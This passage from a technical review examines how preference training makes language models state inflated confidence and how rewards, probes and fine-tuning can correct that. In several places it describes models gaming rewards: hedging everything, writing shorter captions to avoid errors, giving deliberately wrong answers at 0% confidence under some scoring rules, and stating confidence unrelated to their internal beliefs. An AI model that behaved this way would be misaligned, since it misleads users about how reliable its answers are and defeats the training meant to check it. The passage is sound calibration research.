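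The researchers conclude that the model becomes uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. The index is consistent with this, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model's beliefs average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Before training, it claims that half of the statements are true, and its average belief is 0.70 for those and 0.30 for the rest. The correlation between its beliefs and claims is 0.67, so the index is 0.33. After training, it claims that 90% are true, and its average belief is 0.52 for those and 0.32 for the rest. The index rises to 0.80, although the overall distribution of beliefs could be unchanged.

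But the index can't show that beliefs stayed the same. A correlation doesn't change when every belief goes up by the same amount, so RLHF could have raised them all by 20 points without affecting the index. Checking this requires comparing beliefs on the same scenarios before and after training. Since preference training can distort token probabilities, confirming an apparent change in belief would require a second measure, such as a probe.

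These beliefs also concerned facts written in the prompt, such as a product's features, which a model can reread when it answers. It has no such text when it must recall the capital of Vanuatu, so its internal estimate of whether it is right may be easier to disturb.

### A signal can survive without being used

Even if a probe still works after training, the model may have stopped using the information that the probe finds. As a simple illustration, suppose a model has an internal signal s that is −2 for an answer that is probably wrong, 0 for an uncertain one and 2 for one that is probably right. Its stated confidence is

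σ(a × s + b)

where a is how strongly it uses the signal, b is a general push toward confidence, and σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. Preference training could change either a or b:

| | s = −2 | s = 0 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (a = 1, b = 0) | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| More push toward confidence (a = 1, b = 3) | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| The same push, with the signal hardly used (a = 0.1, b = 3) | 94% | 95% | 96% |

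A probe for s would work equally well in all three cases. In the second row, a developer could correct the stated confidence by subtracting the extra push. In the last row, the stated numbers are almost useless, especially if the model rounds them all to 95, but a probe could still detect s. Steering can distinguish these two cases, because changing s would move the stated confidence a lot in the second row and very little in the last.

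The internal uncertainty signal may survive preference training, at least at first. Preference training usually rewards correct answers to some extent, and the signal helps a model choose answers that are likely to be right. Altering how the last few layers turn the signal into words also takes a smaller change than removing it from earlier layers, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model favors small changes.

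Longer training could still weaken the signal. During pretraining, a model that becomes overconfident about the next token gets a higher loss. Preference training has no such penalty if the reward is the same for warranted and unwarranted confidence. Once a is close to zero, a change in s barely affects the stated confidence, so the reward for that confidence does little to keep the signal accurate. Later updates for other reasons could then weaken the signal, unless choosing good answers still depends on it.

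It is not yet known how quickly this would happen, if at all. Leng and colleagues' PPO runs, for example, had only 40 rounds, and companies may train for much longer. A signal that survives a short run on an 8-billion-parameter model may not survive every commercial training process.

### Probing a model throughout training

A direct test would train copies of one SFT model with rewards that differ only in how they treat hedges, as proposed earlier, and save checkpoints of each copy at regular intervals. Researchers would then probe every checkpoint for the correctness signal. None of the comparisons above does this. Du and colleagues used finished models and supplied statements, while Nakkiran and colleagues compared successive training stages but measured sampled answers.

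At each checkpoint, the researchers would need two probes. One would come from the original SFT model and stay fixed, to show whether the old signal still meant the same thing. The other would be fitted again each time, in case the information was still there but in a different form. Steering along the signal would then show whether the model used it. The main possibilities are:

| Original probe | Newly fitted probe | Steering | Likely explanation |
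|---|---|---|---|
| Works, with the same average estimate | Works | Still changes stated confidence | The signal and its use are unchanged |
| Works, with the same average estimate | Works | Has little effect | The signal survives but has lost its influence |
| Works, with a higher average estimate | Works | Still changes stated confidence | The model's internal estimate has risen |
| Fails | Works | Depends on the new direction | The information has moved |
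| Fails | Fails | Has little effect | The signal has weakened, or a linear probe can no longer read it |

The researchers would need to run the probes on the same questions and answers at every checkpoint. Otherwise, a model that learned to answer more questions correctly might seem to have become more confident for no reason. They could also let each checkpoint write its own answers, to see whether the signal still predicted that checkpoint's mistakes.

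Comparing a copy of the model trained with a penalty on hedges to a copy whose reward ignored them would show how much the penalty mattered. If the internal uncertainty signal weakened only in the copy with the penalty, the bias against hedges would have damaged that signal as well as the model's wording. If it weakened equally in both copies, the cause would lie elsewhere in preference training.

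## Changing the reward or the activations to correct stated confidence

Attempts to correct overconfidence also provide evidence about its causes. If researchers change only how the reward responds to stated confidence, and the trained model's stated confidence is then lower, the old reward was at least partly responsible for the difference. But a successful correction doesn't show where the overconfidence began, because a strong enough reward for calibration could also override a tendency learned in pretraining.

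Researchers can also change activations without retraining the model, as Fein and colleagues did in reward models and *Wired for Overconfidence* did in language models. The methods below retrain the language model, so they give more direct evidence about the effects of training.

### Retraining the reward model

Leng and colleagues proposed a method called PPO-M, which teaches the reward model that high confidence suits some responses and not others. They made high-confidence and low-confidence copies of the responses in ordinary preference pairs, as in their test of reward models for bias. They then fine-tuned an existing reward model to minimize

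−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

This loss falls when high confidence raises the score of a chosen response and lowers the score of a rejected one.

Before this retraining, the reward model for Llama 3 preferred the high-confidence copy of 97% of chosen responses and 94% of rejected ones. Afterward, the figures were 64% and 38%. The retraining removed the general preference for high confidence, but the reward model still favored it on more than a third of the rejected responses. Its choices between the original responses, which had no confidence scores, hardly changed.

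The loss doesn't train the reward model to give the highest reward to accurate probabilities. Suppose the only information available about a response is that it has a 70% chance of being the chosen one. The loss is then lowest when high confidence scores about 0.85 points (log(0.7/0.3)) more than low confidence. A language model that fully optimized this reward would nearly always state high confidence in such cases, even though the accurate figure is 70%.

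### Confidence as a stake

PPO-C, the other method from Leng and colleagues, leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence number from the response before the reward model scores it, so the number can't affect that score, r₀. It then calculates the final reward as

r = r₀ + w(r₀ − average)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the average is a running average of recent scores, and w is 2. If the average is 1.0, the rewards are:

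| Score without the confidence number | Model states 90% | Model states 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With w at 2, the formula simplifies to

r − average = 2s(r₀ − average)

Stating 100% confidence therefore doubles the response's distance from the average, in either direction, and stating 0% cancels it. A model that expects to score even slightly above average does best by always stating 100%. Like PPO-M, PPO-C pushes the model toward extreme numbers instead of accurate ones, although a short training run may end well before the model reaches them.

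### Results with the old and new rewards

As a control for PPO-M, Leng and colleagues used their PPO runs with the same confidence requests and the old reward model. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on everyday-knowledge questions (CommonsenseQA), which it answered directly, and on grade-school math (GSM8K), where it reasoned step by step:

| Training | CommonsenseQA: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | GSM8K: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
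|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 0.582 | 76.4% | 0.257 | 0.523 | 73.9% |
| Old reward model, confidence scored | 0.222 | 0.511 | 77.5% | 0.255 | 0.504 | 74.3% |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.557 | 77.1% | 0.191 | 0.550 | 77.0% |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.584 | 77.0% | 0.155 | 0.558 | 76.4% |

PPO-M had a lower ECE than the control that used the old reward model in all 24 comparisons, which covered two language models, six question sets and two ways of prompting. Their accuracy never differed by more than about four points. This is strong evidence that how a reward model scores confidence numbers affects the numbers a language model learns to state.

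Average stated confidence can be at most accuracy plus ECE. On CommonsenseQA, this upper limit was 93% for the SFT model and nearly 100% with the old reward model. PPO-M lowered it to 89% and PPO-C to 82%. The old reward model's direct bias toward high numbers therefore seems to account only for the rise from 93%. To get below 93%, the new rewards had to go beyond removing this bias and favor low confidence on poor responses.

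A cleaner test would remove the confidence number before scoring and set w to 0, so that stated confidence had no effect on the reward. The main comparison doesn't include such a run.

AUROC improved less reliably than ECE. PPO-M had a higher AUROC than the control in 16 of the 24 comparisons, but when Mistral answered directly, its AUROC fell on five of the six question sets. On one set of science questions, Mistral's ECE was only 0.011 and its AUROC was 0.509. It answered 88.8% of them correctly, so it would have done about as well on both measures by stating a confidence of 9 out of 10 every time.

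PPO-M also failed to correct Llama 3's overconfidence on math problems that it had to answer without any working. The model was right 12% of the time, and its ECE of 0.84 implies that it stated about 96% confidence.

### "Chosen" doesn't mean "correct"

Neither method needs an answer key, so developers can use both on ordinary chat data. But raters' choices are a crude substitute for correctness. If two responses both name Luganville as the capital of Vanuatu, a rater may choose the one with the better explanation, and PPO-M will train the reward model to prefer high confidence on a wrong answer. If both name Port Vila, PPO-M will train it to prefer low confidence on the response the rater rejected, even though that answer is right. Leng and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, but a response can be much better than the alternative and still be wrong.

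PPO-C compares each reward score with an average over many prompts. But reward models learn to compare responses to the same prompt, and nothing in their training makes scores for different prompts comparable. If a reward model gives all math answers low scores, PPO-C will teach the language model to state low confidence in math, even when its answers are right.

### The DPO version

Leng and colleagues also added the two PPO-M terms to the DPO loss. They started from a Mistral 7B model that had already had DPO training. As a control, they gave the same model more ordinary DPO training on the same pairs of responses, without the comparisons between high and low confidence. On CommonsenseQA, with direct answers, the results were:

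| Model | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DPO model | 0.177 | 0.574 | 76.8% |
| More ordinary DPO | 0.116 | 0.549 | 77.7% |
| DPO with confidence comparisons | 0.051 | 0.617 | 76.7% |

The additional ordinary training produced about half the reduction in ECE. Without this control, the whole reduction would have looked like evidence about the reward for confidence. Only the version with confidence comparisons improved AUROC.

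On the science questions, that version raised AUROC from 0.581 to 0.724 but raised ECE slightly, from 0.085 to 0.097. A user would probably still be better off with it, because its confidence is a much better guide to which answers to check.

### Proper scoring rules

If developers know the right answers, they can reward a model for stating accurate probabilities. A *scoring rule* assigns points to a stated confidence s based on the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rule is *proper* if stating the true probability earns the most points on average.

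The negative Brier score, −(s − y)², is proper. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average score is

−p(1 − s)² − (1 − p)s² = −p(1 − p) − (s − p)²

Only the last term depends on s, and it is highest when s equals p, so a model that is right 60% of the time does best by saying 60%. PPO-C's stake works differently. If a right answer gained s points and a wrong one lost s points, the average would be s(2p − 1), which is highest at s = 100% for any p above one half.

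Now suppose the reward also contains a bonus of b × s for sounding sure. The model then maximizes

−(s − p)² + bs

which is highest at s = p + b/2. A bonus of 0.4 moves the best report up by 20 points, so a model with a 60% chance of being right should say 80%. Any answer with a true probability of 80% or more gets a stated confidence of 100%, which hides the differences between those answers.

If the developer gives the scoring rule four times as much weight, the same bonus adds only 5 points. A strong calibration reward can therefore hide a bias toward confidence without removing it, which is another reason why a successful correction doesn't prove what caused the overconfidence.

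### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Scoring only calibration would create a new problem. A model that gave a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get a perfect Brier score. An honest attempt with a 50% chance of success would average −0.25. Damani and colleagues avoid this by adding a point for a right answer:

reward = y − (s − y)²

If a calibrated model's answer has probability p of being right, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability of being right.

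Some proper scoring rules don't work in this combination. If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, a calibrated answer with a 50% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0, so the model would get more reward by giving that answer instead.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proves that the Brier version is equivalent to grading a model at every possible confidence threshold. Suppose a system shows an answer only if its stated confidence is at least t. A right answer earns 1 − t points, a wrong one loses t, and a withheld answer earns nothing. This is the same trade-off as Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers, on a different scale. Averaging the points over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives the reward that Damani and colleagues used.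 The reward therefore favors a confidence number that works for both cautious and risk-tolerant users.

#### Results for the combined reward

Damani and colleagues compared the combined reward with their right-or-wrong reward, once with training on HotpotQA and once with training on math problems. They also tested the models on other question sets:

| Test and reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
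| HotpotQA, right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, combined | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets, right-or-wrong | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets, combined | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Math, right-or-wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Math, combined | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Five other sets, right-or-wrong | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Five other sets, combined | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

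The higher AUROCs mean the model did not just learn to subtract a fixed amount from its confidence. Its calibration was still poor on unfamiliar questions, and on some of them its confidence in answers that contradicted each other added up to more than 100%.

The model trained with the combined reward also learned to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, which could have caused the improvement. To check, Damani and colleagues asked the model rewarded only for correct answers to do the same analysis at test time. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the combined-reward model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from training with the combined reward. They didn't train a third model that stated its confidence during training without being scored on it.

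The right-or-wrong reward ignored stated confidence, so the improvement doesn't show that a biased reward had caused the overconfidence. But for the model trained with that reward, token probabilities were a better guide to correctness than stated confidence. On HotpotQA, the average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, while its stated confidence was at chance.

### When a model rarely states low confidence

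Even a good reward can only teach a model about confidence levels that it sometimes states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three open models that had gone through their developers' training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and even wrong answers mostly came with high confidence.

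They then trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with the combined reward. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC didn't rise. Its average confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, although its success rate was 39.1% lower.

Suppose, for example, that a model has a 30% chance of being right, but states 95% confidence in 99 of 100 responses and 30% in the other. Stating 30% gets a clearly better Brier score. But training pushes the model toward a number in proportion to how often the model produces it, just as the push against hedges weakens when hedges become rare. The push toward 30% is therefore about 25 times weaker than if the model used each number half the time. If training samples eight responses to the question, there is a 92% chance that none of them states 30%.

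Wang and colleagues add a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set a target confidence for each response, halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model is right 40% of the time, the target is 70% for a right response and 20% for a wrong one. The average target is still 40%, but the model is trained to state higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. They also balance the examples so that training covers the whole range of confidence levels. They report better calibration and discrimination on 16 benchmarks, with similar accuracy, for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

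This extra stage has to preserve the model's existing knowledge. Damani and colleagues had tried a smaller warm-up on 500 examples before their math training. The warm-up raised AUROC on math from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on the other question sets fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

The finding also means that a failed correction is weak evidence that the original reward was harmless. If a biased reward teaches a model early in training to stop stating low confidence numbers, the model can stay overconfident after developers replace that reward with a fair one.

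### Teaching a model to state its probe's estimate

If a probe can read a better confidence estimate from a model's activations, developers can train the model to state that estimate. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*.

They fitted a linear probe to activations at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, using 10,000 questions from TriviaQA. They had each model answer the training questions many times and replaced its stated confidence with the probe's estimate. When Qwen3 wrongly named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture (it was Glasgow), they changed its confidence from 85 to 66, both in the reasoning and after the final answer. Another language model filtered out responses whose wording didn't fit the new number. They then fine-tuned the base version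 of each model on the edited responses so that it could state a confidence without the probe.

They compared this with other ways to correct Qwen3's confidence. The table gives averages for three factual question sets that they didn't use in training:

| Version of Qwen3-14B | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.542 | 0.715 | 25.8% |
| Original model, confidence rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.274 | 0.714 | 25.8% |
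| Fine-tuned on its original confidence | 0.522 | 0.723 | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuned on its success rate for each question | 0.227 | 0.747 | 27.8% |
| Fine-tuned on the probe's estimate | 0.113 | 0.783 | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuned on the probe's average for each question | 0.099 | 0.785 | 28.0% |

Fine-tuning on the original confidence numbers left the model almost as overconfident as before, so the improvement came from the new numbers. This control also supports a rival explanation for overconfidence, that examples with inflated confidence can make a model overconfident, or keep it that way, without any preference training.

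#### What the fine-tuned model learned

The higher AUROC, which rescaling alone couldn't have produced, suggests that fine-tuning helped the model use information it already had.

The comparison with success rates strengthens this interpretation. On the training questions, a model's success rate over repeated attempts estimated its chance of being right more accurately than the probe's output did. Yet fine-tuning on the success rate worked less well on new questions than fine-tuning on the probe's output. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's output is easier to learn because it depends only on information in the model's activations, while the success rate also contains variation that the model can only memorize.

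They tested this by combining the two sets of labels. ECE was 0.145 with the probe's ranking of the training examples and the success rates' range of values, and 0.233 with the success rates' ranking and the probe's range. Most of the benefit therefore came from the probe's ranking rather than its lower values.

Fine-tuning the finished reasoning model instead of the base version also worked, with an ECE of 0.135 and an AUROC of 0.774. So later training hadn't erased the information or made the model unable to express it. The existing method ConfTuner can close the gap without a probe, by training the final confidence number directly on whether the answer was right. In the same tests, it had a slightly higher ECE than the probe method (0.125) but a better AUROC (0.815).

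ConfTuner has a different weakness, which is that the confidence it states can be inconsistent within a response. About 22% of its responses stated a confidence during the reasoning as well as at the end, and in 28% of those, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points. After fine-tuning on the probe's estimate, only 0.1% of the responses that stated both had a gap that large. *RL-ARC* (2026) also addresses confidence in both the reasoning and the final statement, using reinforcement learning.

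#### The limits of what the model knows

Better reporting of confidence can't correct errors that the model doesn't represent as doubtful. The probe was good at identifying which questions the model could answer, but much worse at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question, where its AUROC was 0.65 for Qwen3.

Xi and colleagues also tested multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average estimate was still 0.67, and the fine-tuned model also remained confident. Training a model's stated confidence to match its internal estimate therefore fixes only part of its overconfidence. The rest comes from mistaken beliefs, which require new information to correct.

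### Hedging to avoid penalties

A reward that penalizes confident errors can make a model hedge everything. The Brier score discourages this for numerical confidence, because stating 10% confidence in a correct answer incurs a penalty of 0.81. Rewards for ordinary prose often have no similar penalty for underconfidence.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a study of detailed image captions, treats excessive hedging as a way to game the reward. A model that isn't sure about the color of an awning can write "possibly red or orange" and avoid a definite mistake. The judge that scores the captions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, therefore counts a hedge as an error if the image clearly supports a definite claim. The reward R also shrinks when a caption contains too many hedges:

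new reward = R × exp(−c × excess hedges)

The number of hedges a caption can contain without penalty depends on its length. If c were 0.1, five hedges beyond that number would reduce the reward by about 39%.

The judge's rule treats hedges almost fairly, since it penalizes only those that the image makes unnecessary. The formula is cruder because it penalizes every hedge above the allowance. A blurry photograph may justify ten hedges, but the model would still lose reward for any above the allowance. The formula is meant to stop one form of gaming, but it partly brings back a flat penalty for uncertainty.

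A model can also avoid errors by saying less, which counting hedges alone would miss. When the judge gave each caption a single overall score, training reduced unsupported claims, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts. In another comparison, which didn't use the hedge formula, increasing the penalty for severe errors reduced unsupported claims from 2.18 to 1.32 per caption but raised missing facts from 0.49 to 0.92.

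### The cost in helpfulness

Corrections to stated confidence have had little effect on standard measures of helpfulness. Leng and colleagues tested their models on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a language model judges the responses:

| Model and training | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, ordinary PPO | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3, old reward model, confidence scored | 7.81 | 13.4 |
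| Llama 3, PPO-M | 8.05 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3, PPO-C | 7.87 | 13.7 |
| Mistral, ordinary PPO | 7.84 | 10.5 |
| Mistral, PPO-M | 7.95 | 9.9 |
| Mistral, PPO-C | 7.92 | 11.4 |

The differences are small and go in both directions. For Llama 3, the version that kept the biased reward model but added requests for confidence scored lowest. Leng and colleagues suspect that repeating the same request made the training prompts less varied, and they found that MT-Bench scores fell as they repeated it more often.

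These benchmarks don't require confidence scores, so they show that the correction did little damage to ordinary answers. They don't measure whether people would accept an answer that comes with "Confidence: 4". Damani et al. and Xi et al. measured accuracy and calibration, but not whether users liked the results.

Experiments with people give some reason for optimism. Players in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game made good use of hedges that matched the AI agent's errors, and Gaertig and Simmons found that people didn't think less of advisers who gave numerical probabilities. But the corrected models are far less reliable than the agent in that game. At an AUROC of 0.69, a wrong answer gets higher confidence than a right one in about three of ten comparisons, if there are few ties. Users would often see low confidence on good answers, and might ignore the numbers or trust the model less in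 general.

Researchers could have people use a corrected and an uncorrected model on many questions and tell them which answers were right. They would need to record both people's ratings and their decisions. If people make better decisions with the corrected model but rate it lower, developers who keep training on those ratings would again reward the model for sounding sure.
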